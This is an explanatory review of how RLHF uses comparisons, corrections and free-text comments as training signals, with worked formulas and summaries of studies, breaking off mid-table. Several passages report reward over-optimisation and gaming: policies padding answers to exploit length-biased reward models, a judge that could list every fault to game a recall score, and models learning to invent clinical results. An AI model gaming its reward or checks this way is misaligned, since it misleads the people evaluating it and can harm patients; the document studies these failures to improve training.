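# Corrections and natural-language feedback as training signals in RLHF

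## RLHF, its types of feedback, and the tradeoff between richness and effort

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system towards goals that nobody can write down as a formula. People judge samples of the system's output, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the system then learns to produce output that the second model scores highly. Developers of large language models use RLHF to turn a model that continues text plausibly into one whose answers people rate highly.

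In RLHF, people usually give feedback by choosing the better of two answers. Someone who has just read both could tell the developer much more by fixing the worse answer or writing a sentence on what is wrong with it. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) surveyed the weaknesses of RLHF in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and argued that richer feedback also has limits. It takes more effort to give, and comments in ordinary words are hard to turn into a reward.

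### The three steps, on a model that summarises posts

Casper and colleagues use "RLHF" for methods that combine collecting feedback, fitting a reward model, and optimising a policy. The policy is the model being trained, which assigns a probability to each possible output. The reward model predicts how people would judge an output, usually as a single number.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), for example, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI set out to train a model to write short summaries of Reddit posts. They began with a language model that they had already finetuned on summaries written by the people who wrote the posts.

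To collect feedback, they first gathered summaries of each post from several sources, including the current policy and the original author, and hired labelers to pick the better of two. The public dataset holds 64,832 such comparisons. To make a reward model, they then took a copy of the finetuned model, added an output layer that produces one number, and trained it to give the labelers' choice the higher score. Finally, they optimised the policy with reinforcement learning. The policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring summaries more probable.

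The score in that last step includes a penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here x is the post, y the summary, r the reward model's score, π the policy and π₀ the model it started from. The penalty grows as the policy moves away from π₀, and β sets the penalty's weight. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained on only a narrow range of summaries. When the team weakened it, labelers at first liked the results better, then worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. This is called over-optimisation, where training against an imperfect reward keeps raising the score while true quality falls.

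With a sensible penalty, the method worked well. Labelers preferred summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original authors' summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, the rate was 43%.

### What a comparison leaves out

To get from choices to scores, the reward model needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model:

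P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Equal scores give a 50% chance either way, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training looks for the scores that make the labelers' actual choices most probable, which means minimising, on average over the dataset,

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the chosen summary already leads by 2, the loss is about 0.13 and training barely changes the scores. If it trails by 2, the loss is about 2.13 and training shifts the scores strongly in its favor. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score would leave it unchanged. Stiennon and colleagues therefore set the zero point at the average score of the original authors' summaries.

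Each label in this loss is a choice between two options, so it carries at most one bit, and all 64,832 labels would fit into about 8 kilobytes. Disagreement reduces the information further. The labelers matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time, and the researchers matched each other only 73% of the time. If the researchers' choice is correct and both answers are equally likely beforehand, a labeler with 77% accuracy provides about 0.22 bits per comparison.

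A preference label also doesn't record how much better the preferred answer is. A summary that wins because it avoids a clumsy phrase gets the same label as one that wins because it avoids a falsehood. The Bradley–Terry model does yield numerical gaps between answers, but these are based on how often one answer wins, which is a poor measure of importance. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that nearly everyone will choose a text without an obvious spelling mistake over the same text with one, and sound medical advice over dangerous advice. The win rates are the same even though the medical choice matters far more. A typical dataset also contains each pair only once, so it doesn't show how often one answer would beat the other.

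They also prove that no algorithm can fix this using comparisons alone. In the proof, two models differ on two prompts, and each model is better on one of them. Two developers agree on which answer is better for each prompt but disagree on which prompt matters more. The developers produce identical comparison data, so any algorithm must choose the same model for both, and that model is wrong for one of them.

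Casper and colleagues give a numerical example of how comparisons can favour the worse action. An evaluator always values actions of type A at 1. The evaluator values actions of type B at 10 in 40% of cases, but overlooks their merit in the other 60% and values them at 0. The average valuation of B is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, four times that of A, yet A wins 60% of the comparisons. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these comparisons gives A a reward log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher than B's, and a policy that maximises this reward will produce A. Raising B's value from 10 to 10,000 would change nothing, since B would still lose 60% of the comparisons. If the zeros are mistakes, B is worth 10 every time and the error is worse than the averages suggest. As Casper and colleagues put it, comparisons favour a high median over a high average, and here B's median valuation is 0 while A's is 1.

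Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) give the general theory in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They call anything that influences the evaluator but is not available to the reward model "hidden context". They prove that when there is hidden context, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. In the A/B case those chances are 60% and 40%. A least-squares fit to numerical ratings would instead recover the average ratings, 1 and 4.

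Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda ranking and the ranking by average value agree if the hidden noise has the same distribution for every option and is reasonably well behaved. The A/B example deliberately breaks this condition, since A has no noise and B has a lot. They also broke it in a small simulation. Options ranged from 0 to 1, and each option's average value equalled its position, but above 0.8 the value was either double the position or zero. By their formula, an option at 0.79 has an 89% average chance of beating another, while an option at 0.81 has about 46%. The scores they learned from simulated comparisons followed the Borda count rather than the average. They don't consider this purely a defect, because a system that followed averages would favor whichever minority held the most extreme preferences, which they consider potentially dangerous.

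For summaries, the condition probably fails wherever merit is easy to miss. A summary that keeps an unobtrusive but crucial detail is a B.

### Five kinds of feedback

According to the survey, comparison feedback is the most common kind, but it doesn't show precisely how strongly the person prefers the winner. Scalar feedback, a numerical rating, is more expressive, but people calibrate their numbers badly, differ from one another and find rating harder than choosing. Label feedback, in which the person sorts an output into a category, can be quick, but it misleads the learner when the right category is not on the list.

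Correction feedback is an improved version of the model's own output. For example, a labeler might add the main point of a post to a summary that omits it. The reward model can then learn to score the corrected version above the original. Casper and colleagues object that corrections are "relatively high effort" and depend on the evaluator's skill. The studies they cite for its successes come from robotics.

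Language feedback is a comment in ordinary words, such as "this never mentions that they have already met". According to the survey, people can convey a lot of information per evaluation this way, which reduces ambiguity about what they want. However, capturing that information in a reward model is "a challenging inverse learning problem". Imprecise speech and cultural differences in language use make it harder. The survey mentions research on inferring rewards from language that might help, but reports that nobody had applied those techniques to large language models as of 2023.

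Stiennon and colleagues, who ran a comparison study, had already suggested in 2020 that labelers could also edit outputs or explain their choices, and that both could help train better reward models.

### Why the survey calls the tradeoff fundamental

Casper and colleagues divide the problems of RLHF into tractable ones, which better methodology could reasonably address within RLHF, and fundamental ones, which only a method outside RLHF could overcome. (They write at one point that fundamental problems "could be fully addressed with RLHF", evidently a slip for "could not".) They admit that the distinction is not sharp. They classify the tradeoff between the richness and the efficiency of feedback as fundamental. Their appendix justifies this in one sentence, saying that the tradeoff is unavoidable in practice because richer annotations take more effort.

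The premise is plausible, but the classification is odd, because a careful comment takes just as long to write for any other method that learns from people's comments. The survey classifies another problem in the same list, the difficulty of representing a diverse society with one reward function, as a limitation of AI alignment in general rather than of RLHF. That classification would also fit the tradeoff between richness and effort.

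A method outside RLHF could avoid converting comments into a reward. The survey's definition of RLHF requires a reward model, so it excludes Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF), which finetunes the policy on answers that a model has rewritten to follow people's comments. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) tried ILF on the same Reddit task, and *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (2023) applied it to programming. Whether the definition of RLHF should require a reward model is partly a matter of taste. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that RLHF without reward learning is possible, though they too concentrate on methods that learn a reward.

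Jérémy Scheurer, first author of the ILF summarisation paper, and Tomasz Korbak, one of its co-authors, also co-wrote the Casper survey. The judgement that language is rich but awkward to fit into a reward model therefore comes in part from researchers who had just developed an alternative to the reward model. They knew the difficulty first-hand, and they also had a stake in the alternative.

### Effort per label and learning per hour

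Richer feedback is not necessarily less efficient, even if every richer label takes more time or money to produce. A developer with a fixed budget cares how much the model improves per hour or dollar of labelling, not just how much effort each label takes. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical review of the method, relays a finding that language feedback takes labelers about three times as long as a preference. At that rate, a comment is more efficient per hour than a comparison if it improves the model more than three times as much. The result per dollar may differ, because a labeler who can write good corrections may charge more than one who can only choose between responses.

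A single comparison takes little effort, but collecting enough of them to be useful takes a lot. Stiennon and colleagues spent thousands of labeler hours on theirs, and found that doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1%. Some of this effort is wasted on pairs that provide little information. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) proposes a way to choose pairs that gives more information per preference than random pairing when the labeling budget is tight.

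Whitfill and Slocum provide the clearest evidence that richer feedback need not take much more effort. They asked five labelers how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, across more than 25,000 pairs, and trained the model to match the stated amounts. The labelers estimated that this took 6–10% longer than just choosing the better answer. In a small test where labelers could also say which of two whole models they preferred, training on the amounts picked the right model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on choices alone.

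Full-scale training gave a weaker result. On held-out pairs the two methods performed about the same, at 51.6% and 51.1%, barely above chance. The amounts helped on the pairs labelers cared most about (56.7% against 52.8%) but hurt on questions of style. The timing figure is also anecdotal. Still, a gain of about four points on the important cases is worth a tenth more work, and it came from a kind of numerical feedback that the survey had described as cognitively demanding.

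The most informative type of feedback can depend on how much feedback is available. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how far each type narrows down the possible reward functions in small grid worlds, where an agent moves from square to square. With five queries, full demonstrations of good behaviour narrowed down the possibilities most, because each one rules out many reward functions at once. With unlimited queries, comparisons narrowed them down most, followed by corrections and then demonstrations.

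That ranking is based on the number of queries, not the time each one takes. It also applies poorly to language models. In the proof, comparisons beat corrections because they can rank paths that start from different places, while a correction has to start where the original did. Comparisons lacked that advantage in the Reddit study, where labelers only compared two summaries of the same post. A corrected summary and its original provide the same kind of comparison.

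## Corrections: how an edited answer trains a reward model, and what it costs

When a labeler corrects an answer instead of choosing between two, the reward model can train on the result just as it does on a comparison, with the correction as the chosen answer and the original as the rejected one.

Suppose someone posts that a wedding is on 12 June, and the model's summary gives the date as 21 June. The labeler changes "21" to "12" and leaves the rest alone. Training with the comparison loss then raises the corrected summary's score relative to the original's.

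The advantage of this pair is that only the date differs. Two separately written summaries would differ in dozens of ways, any of which might explain the labeler's choice. Whatever the original and corrected versions share contributes about equally to both scores and mostly cancels out. In the simplest case, the reward is a weighted sum of features, r = w · φ(x, y), and each training step moves the weights in proportion to φ(x, corrected) − φ(x, original), so features with the same value in both versions don't affect the step.

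The labeler knew which word was wrong and that it contradicted the post. Neither fact enters the loss, which depends only on which version was preferred. The pair fits the rules "summaries should agree with the post" and "earlier dates are better" equally well. Ruling out the second rule takes many other pairs, in which some edits make the date earlier and others make it later.

### What else an edit changes

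Editors rarely change only the error. For the dataset described in *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA had people edit model answers. Edited coding answers grew by 782 characters on average, from 2,244 to 3,026, probably because editors added comments and explanations or handled extra cases. A reward model that ignored the code and gave one point for every 391 characters would score a typical edit two points above its original. With a lead that large, further training would do little to make the model use anything other than length. A policy that maximised this reward would pad its answers.

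In correction data, the preferred answer always comes from the editor and the rejected one from the model, so any habit of the editor's, not just a tendency in length, helps predict the label.

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence in a simulation, reported in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. They generated six types of feedback (ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and preferences between descriptions) in ten environments, mostly simulated robots learning to move, plus some driving tasks. To make a correction, they restarted an expert agent from the point where a flawed stretch of behaviour began, and kept the expert's version if it earned more reward. They trained on the pair with the comparison loss. In the robot locomotion tasks, most feedback types produced rewards that correlated highly with the true reward. Corrections and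 demonstrations correlated less well, which Metz and colleagues attribute to the fact that both depend on the expert's behaviour rather than directly on the true reward.

Some rewards that correlated poorly with the true reward still trained good agents, and comparisons had no consistent advantage over the other types of feedback. However, the simulation used no human annotators or language models, and its corrections replaced whole stretches of behaviour, which is more like rewriting a summary than fixing a date in it.

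### Time and money

Casper and colleagues called corrections relatively high effort but gave no figure. *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024) gives figures for the ILF code experiment, in which annotators commented on each bug in short Python programs that a model had got wrong, then wrote corrected programs. The comment and correction together took 27 minutes on average and cost $23, or about $51 an hour. The fastest tenth of samples took 4 minutes or less, and the slowest tenth took 43 minutes or more.

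The model had failed all 30 attempts on 321 tasks. Annotators were told to pick a failed attempt that looked easy to fix, so the corrections covered the easy cases. The researchers kept a sample only if the repaired program passed its tests, the comment was correct and the edit changed less than half of the program, which left 195 samples. If the team paid for one sample on each of the 321 tasks, each usable sample cost about $38.

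The summarisation data and the human evaluations together cost $40,000. For each post, one worker chose between two summaries, commented on a third and wrote an ideal summary. Neither figure gives the cost of a correction alone, because the $23 also paid for a comment and the $40,000 paid for several things, none of them an edit of the model's own summary.

No published study seems to have timed people both correcting and comparing the same answers. The nearest evidence comes from machine translation, where *Correct Me If You Can* (2020) found that correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking its errors, and 42 more clicks and keystrokes. Explaining a judgement can also be slow. The 21 evaluators in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) took just under a minute to judge an item and then about five minutes to talk through their reasons.

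### Edits that only have to help

Correcting an answer also takes more knowledge than comparing answers. Someone can see that a program crashes without knowing how to repair it. For coding and science tasks, NVIDIA's vendor recruited only annotators with relevant qualifications, such as a degree in the field or experience as a software engineer.

How much skill an editor needs depends on how the developer uses the edit. A model trained to imitate the edited text is also trained to imitate every fault the editor missed. Less skill is needed when the edit only has to be better than the original, since it can then still contain many faults. Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024) base a training algorithm, CoRLL, on this kind of comparison in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*.

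Let y be the model's output, ȳ the edited version, y* the best possible output and R* the user's own valuation, which the algorithm never observes. Tucker and colleagues assume that

R*(ȳ) − R*(y) ≥ α [R*(y*) − R*(y)] − ξ

The edit must close at least a fraction α of the gap between the output and the best possible one. The term ξ allows for edits that fall short or make the output worse. If the output is worth 4 and the best possible one is worth 10, then with α = 0.25 and ξ = 0, the edit must be worth at least 5.5.

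Their main theorem concerns average regret, which is how far the model's outputs fall below the best ones, averaged over T rounds:

average regret ≤ (total ξ + L) / (αT)

Here L is the total value the model loses by ranking pairs wrongly. By the assumption, the gap to the best output is at most 1/α times the user's improvement plus the allowance. The model always outputs the text it scores highest, so it must have scored y at least as high as ȳ. Each improvement therefore reveals a ranking mistake of the same size, and these mistakes add up to L. If L grows more slowly than T and the allowances are zero, average regret shrinks towards zero. Editors with α = 0.1 make the bound ten times looser than perfect editors would, but it still shrinks.

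The theorem doesn't guarantee that a language model will learn to rank this well, so the experiments matter a lot. CoRLL uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and applies the comparison loss to the policy itself, with β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] as the score. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred CoRLL's model to the starting model 67% of the time, compared with 56% for a model trained on ordinary comparisons. On a general assistant task, the figures were 59% and 54%. The results barely changed when the feedback was noisy, even though more than a third of the supposed improvements late in training were worse than the originals.

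In these experiments, an expert model already trained on preference data for the task supplied the improvements, rather than a person. In the runs behind these win rates, it wrote entirely new answers, and CoRLL received the one that beat the original by the smallest margin. In other runs, the expert rewrote only the last five tokens of a summary, roughly a few words, and the policy still improved. The ordinary comparisons had no help from the expert, because both answers came from the model in training. So the experiments show that a small improvement can be more informative than a comparison, but they don't measure how much work it would take a person to make such an improvement.

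### Marking the fault and leaving the rewrite to a model

People who can't write a better answer may still be able to point out what is wrong with one. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked four annotators to read pairs of long answers by a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list and chose the better answer. The same model then rewrote each answer, fixing one disliked passage at a time. Each rewrite and the version before it formed a preference pair, which gave 1,303 pairs from 277 answers. These rewrites are refinements rather than corrections because a model wrote the new text.

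Choosing between two answers took 419 seconds, and the full procedure took 455, only 9% more. The contrast with *PERSONAJUDGE* probably comes from the task, since annotators here needed about seven minutes to read and compare two long answers, and they mostly ticked boxes instead of talking through their reasons.

The extra 36 seconds seem to have been worthwhile. Based on human judges' choices, the original model had an Elo rating of 1383, the model trained on comparisons 1465, and the model trained on stepwise rewrites 1634. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess, the 169-point lead of stepwise rewrites over comparisons means winning about 73% of the time. But the judges made only 263 comparisons, and the 95% interval for that lead runs from 4 to 247 points. Training on pairs of each original answer and its final rewrite worked nearly as well, at 1612. Finetuning on the final rewrites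 alone left the original model's rating unchanged.

CH-Wang and colleagues also found that DPO could fail badly on the stepwise pairs, and they used a different loss for their main results. A likely reason is that DPO's loss depends only on the relative probability of the two versions, so training can lower the probability of both as long as the original's falls faster. When the two texts share nearly every word, it is hard to lower one's probability without lowering the other's. This similarity helps a reward model locate the error, but it can harm a policy trained directly on the same pair.

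### How Meta and NVIDIA used human edits

According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's annotators ranked two answers, as in ordinary comparison work, and then improved the preferred one, either by editing it themselves or by prompting the model with feedback. For part of the data, this produced a ranking of three answers, with the edited answer first, the chosen answer second, and the rejected answer last. Editing at this stage takes less extra work because the annotator has already read both answers.

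NVIDIA used its edits to train a model that improves other models' answers. Several annotators commented on each answer, and a separate group edited it to follow the comments. The dataset for this model contains 14,461 edited answers. It leaves out the worst answers, those that most annotators had rated "not helpful", because they would have needed a complete rewrite.

Besides problems with skill, many editors in the early rounds ignored the comments and changed whatever they thought needed changing. These bad edits shortened answers by 122 characters on average. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to deleting being easier than writing.

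The model that NVIDIA finetuned on the good edits returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the comments pointed out clear faults. Human editors keep most of the original words, so a model can match most of their words by copying the original. Wang and colleagues then trained a reward model on pairs in which a good edit beat either a bad edit or the untouched original. They used it for reinforcement learning, and the copying stopped. But the score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user questions, only went from 86.4 to 87.0, well within the margin of error. The reward model was trained on general and science answers, where good edits added only about 33 characters, and not on the coding edits, which had grown much longer.

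### Edits that people make anyway

Users of writing assistants and coding tools routinely correct model output for their own purposes, and the developer pays nothing for these edits. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to train a model on an edit: the model can imitate the edited text, learn to prefer it to the original, or treat the amount of editing as a penalty to reduce. In the paper's theory, imitation works well when users tend to edit all the way to the best version. Preference pairs also work when users fix a little at a time, provided the data covers the kinds of output the trained model will produce.

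A language model acted as the user in tests of the first two methods. A thorough user edited each text to satisfy every item on a hidden list of style preferences, while a partial user addressed only some of them. The table shows how much a thorough user still had to change after training, as a share of the answer's length, so lower is better.

| Training method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
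|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitating the edit | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference pairs (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Training a model to imitate partially edited summaries barely helped, as the theory suggests. On thoroughly edited summaries, training on preference pairs alone did worse than no training, and the resulting models tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. Adding the imitation and preference losses together helped a great deal on summaries but made no difference on partially edited emails.

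Unlike these simulated users, real users know things the model doesn't. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined 30,000 patient visits for which an AI product had drafted the clinical notes. They estimate that more than 45% of the notes that clinicians edited contain at least one change with no support in the model's input, such as a test result that came in separately. The edit may be correct, but a model trained on it learns to add test results it hasn't seen. A reward model that sees only the same input can't tell a real result from an invented one, so it would learn to prefer notes with more results.

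Because real clinical edits are private, Jeong and colleagues built a substitute from 5,821 public hospital records. They had GPT-5.5 edit model-written summaries to match what the clinicians had written, then finetuned three small models on the results. For one model, Qwen-2.5-7B, overlap with the clinicians' medical terms rose from 0.25 to 0.38, but its factual accuracy rating fell from 3.39 to 1.94 out of 5. The other two models showed the same pattern.

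Undoing the unsupported edits before training largely solved this. The models still covered more of what clinicians would write, with little or no loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners checked summaries for ten admissions. In nine, they found the summary from the model trained on filtered edits at least as faithful to the records as the untrained model's. The untrained model was more faithful than the model trained on raw edits in eight. The filter was a language model, and on one set of summaries it agreed with clinicians 78% of the time about whether the records supported an edit.

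## Free-text feedback: turning comments into rewards

A correction shows a better answer but leaves the learner to infer the reason for the change. A comment can give that reason, but the learner still has to turn the comment into a reward. Casper and colleagues noted that imprecise speech and cultural differences make this conversion hard.

It is an inverse problem because a person starts with wishes and writes a comment, and the learner has to work back from the comment to the wishes. Bayes' rule sets out the calculation:

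P(r | f, x) ∝ P(f | r, x) P(r)

Here f is the comment, r is one possible reward function, and x is the prompt and the model's answer. P(r) is the probability of r before the comment, and P(r | f, x) is its probability afterwards. P(f | r, x) is the speaker model, the probability that someone whose preferences match r would write f after seeing x.

The speaker model is the difficult term. For comparisons, the Bradley–Terry formula serves as the speaker model, and it only has to divide the probability between two possible responses. Someone writing a comment could write any sentence, and decides what to mention and how bluntly. Nobody has a formula for those decisions, and the comments alone aren't enough to infer one. For example, "quite good" could come from a delighted reader who understates things or a lukewarm one who doesn't.

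### "Make it more formal"

Suppose a user reads a draft letter to a landlord and writes "make it more formal". The user may want only this letter to be more formal, or may want every answer to be. Say the learner starts out 60% confident that such a user means only this letter. (All the numbers in this example are made up.)

Now assume that users who want a lasting change usually say "always". Users who mean only this letter write the bare words "make it more formal" 50% of the time, while users who mean every answer do so 10% of the time. Multiplying by the starting probabilities gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for this letter and 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 for every answer. The probability that the user means only this letter rises to 0.30 / 0.34, or 88%.

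But some people treat their comments as standing instructions and add "just this once" when they want an exception. For them, the 50% and the 10% swap places, so the products become 0.06 and 0.20. The learner should then be 77% confident that the user means every answer. The comment, the letter and the starting probabilities are the same as before, so the different result comes entirely from the assumption about how people talk.

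Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) found in *RLVF* that a model with a comment such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss" in its prompt also applies it where it isn't relevant. Among the existing methods they tested, those that made the model follow a comment more closely where it applied also changed the model's behaviour more where it didn't.

C3PO uses GPT-4 to guess which prompts a comment applies to. One comment, for example, was to answer specific Python coding questions with only code and no explanation. GPT-4 writes questions that the comment covers, such as how to write a queue class, and near misses, such as whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing. The model answers all of them, then revises only the answers to which the comment applies. It is trained with the DPO loss to favour each revised answer over the original, and is also trained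 to keep giving its original answers to the near misses and to unrelated questions. C3PO followed comments about as well as prompting did and reduced overgeneralisation by 30%.

Stephan and colleagues also work out what reward these pairs imply:

r(x, y) = log [π⁺(y|x) / π⁻(y|x)]

In this formula, x is the prompt alone and y is the answer. π⁻ is the original model, and π⁺ is the same model when asked to revise its answer in light of the comment. An answer that becomes ten times as probable when the model is given the comment gets a reward of log 10 ≈ 2.3. The reward is only as accurate as the model's understanding of the comment. The user never confirms GPT-4's guess about the scope.

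### Speaker models written by hand

As early as 2018, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* suggested translating people's comments into the rigid format that reward models train on. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treated every kind of feedback as a choice that reveals a reward, because the person is more likely to pick the options that the reward favours. A comparison is a choice between two answers, and a comment is a choice among all the sentences the person might have written. Casper and colleagues warn that this approach is sensitive to assumptions about the person.

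*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which a learner steered a robot around a screen to collect coloured shapes without knowing what each was worth. A human teacher, who could see the values, sent chat messages after each round. When a program took the learner's place, it gave each message a sentiment score and worked out what the message was about. "Good job" refers to everything the robot just collected, while "I think Yellow is bad" refers only to yellow things. The program then used linear regression to find the values that best explained the sentiment scores.

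This program had two versions. The "literal" one used only the sentiment in the words, while the "pragmatic" one also assumed that a bare mention, such as "pink circles", is praise, and that anything the teacher doesn't mention isn't worth collecting. On the same recorded messages, the literal program scored 31% of the maximum and the pragmatic one 38%. With live teachers, the literal program scored 35%, the pragmatic one 43%, and human learners, who could also see their running score, 44%. Two simple assumptions about how people talk therefore closed most of the gap between the literal program and human learners.

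This worked because the researchers could list everything a teacher might care about (three colours and three shapes) and the words for them. Nobody can write such a list for a good summary, which is probably one reason nobody had applied these techniques to large language models by 2023.

### Language models as interpreters

More recent methods leave the interpretation to a language model, which has learned a lot about how people talk from its training text. In *From Words To Rewards*, Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2026) recruited 26 people to guide an agent through a small grid along a path that only the participants could see. After each attempt, a participant wrote a comment such as "Go above the clock". GPT-4o received the comment, the agent's route and the positions of landmarks like the clock, and returned a list of squares labelled good or bad. The agent estimated the probability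 that each square was on the path, starting at 0.5. A first label moved the estimate to 0.75 if it was good or 0.25 if it was bad. The agent then took the route that looked best.

At first, none of the agents learned the exact path from four comments. One participant, for example, told the agent to follow the gray path to the star, but the agent didn't know where either was. The researchers then asked participants to describe particular squares and to avoid comparing attempts or referring to the hidden path. With these instructions, 25.5% of the agents learned the exact path from four comments, while none did from four comparisons. Of the agents that received the true reward for every square they visited, 25% learned it.

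After one round, the comments even did better than the true rewards, because a comment can direct the agent to squares it has never visited, while a comparison only covers routes it has already tried.

The instructions solved part of the speaker-model problem by getting people to talk in a way the model could interpret, but about 29% of the labels were still wrong. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm and a Rubik's cube, but they leave finetuning language models to future work.

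*Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) finetunes language models by turning comments into rewards for particular passages of an answer. GPT-4o writes a critique of the answer, then quotes the passages that the critique praises or faults. A smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, learns to produce both the critique and the list of passages, and serves as the reward model. During reinforcement learning, each token (a word or piece of a word) gets a reward of +1 if it is in a praised passage, −1 if it is in a faulted passage, and 0 otherwise.

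An ordinary reward model would give the whole wedding summary a lower score for the wrong date, 21 June, and training would need many samples to link the lower score to the date. Text2Grad can assign a reward of −1 to "21" without penalizing the other words.

On the Reddit posts that Scheurer and colleagues had collected for ILF, Text2Grad's summaries scored 0.291 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with human-written summaries. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, scored 0.262 with a single reward per summary. On four sets of programming problems, Text2Grad's model solved 66.1% on average and PPO's solved 62.5%. Having GPT-4o reason through a critique before marking passages helped, since the programming result fell to 59.2% without that step.

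GPT-4o wrote the comments in these runs, but another run on the Reddit posts used human feedback and scored 0.286, nearly as high. This is decent evidence that the conversion works on human comments, at least for short summaries.

The conversion still loses a lot of information. If the comment on the wedding summary gives the right date, the −1 on "21" doesn't convey it. Clumsy and dangerous phrases also receive the same penalty per token. Some faults, such as omissions, can't be located in the text at all. In one of the paper's examples, the critique is that a summary leaves out a writer's worry about having a manuscript rejected. Since missing text can't be quoted, GPT-4o marked "first time author" and "finding a good editor" as the poor passages. The policy then learns to avoid two harmless phrases, and the reward gives it no incentive to mention the worry.

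The reward model also only approximates GPT-4o's labels. On the Reddit summaries, GPT-4o had marked just 58% of the tokens that the reward model marked as bad, and the reward model missed more than half of the tokens that GPT-4o had marked.

### Checking a judge's reasons against human comments

Many developers now use reward models that write a critique of two answers before choosing one. Training usually rewards these models for choosing the answer that people preferred, but with only two options, a model can easily be right for the wrong reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' critiques with the human comments in NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data. Even when the choice was correct, the critique was flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter model.

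This Alibaba team therefore uses human comments to reward good reasons. A judge gets 0 for a wrong choice and 1 for a right one, plus a bonus if the choice is right and its main points match the human's. GPT-5-mini extracts the main points from both texts and computes an F1 score, which combines the share of the judge's points that the human also made with the share of the human's points that the judge found. The bonus requires a score above 0.5. If the human made two points and the judge made three, matching one gives a score of 0.4 and no bonus, while matching both gives 0.8 and earns the bonus. Counting only the share of the human's points would have been easier to game, since a judge could list every fault it could think of.

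Human comments helped GPT-5-mini judge whether a critique was sound. On 49 hand-checked examples, its accuracy was 86% when it could compare the critique with a human comment and 49% without one.

Most preference datasets contain no comments, so the team trained another model to predict the bonus and used its predictions for the remaining data. They kept updating this model during training because its accuracy fell as the judge's critiques changed. The bonus modestly improved the 7-billion-parameter judge, raising its average score across seven test sets from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper prints 64.8%, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%.) The effect on a policy was larger. Four language models compared answers from a policy trained with this judge and one trained with a choice-only judge. On average, they chose the first policy's answers 52% of the time and the second's 39%.

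This method largely avoids inferring a reward from a comment. The preference still determines which answer should rank higher, and the comment only helps check that the judge has identified the same points as the person.

### Fresh comments during training

All of these reward models are prone to over-optimisation as the policy's answers drift from those in the training data. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) addresses this by collecting new comments as training proceeds.

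An expert writes detailed critiques of the policy's outputs, each ending in a score out of 100. A weaker reward model learns from the critiques, and the policy trains against it for a few hundred steps. The expert then critiques a new batch of outputs from the current policy. The reward model learns from these critiques too, and the policy's training resumes.

They tried this on two tasks. In the first, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote experiment plans for AI alignment research, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. In both, the reward model started as a copy of the model being trained.

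To set an upper limit, they trained each policy directly on the expert's scores. This took about 100,000 expert samples and raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They then measured what share of that gain each method that used fewer expert samples recovered. For example, a method that recovered 80% on stories gained about 31 points. The table also shows how many fewer expert samples each method needed than direct training.

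| How the reward model used the expert's feedback | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all; it only had the expert's grading instructions | 8% | 39% |
| Scoring guide in its prompt, based on the critiques | up to 35%, 50 times fewer samples | about 35%, 30 times fewer |
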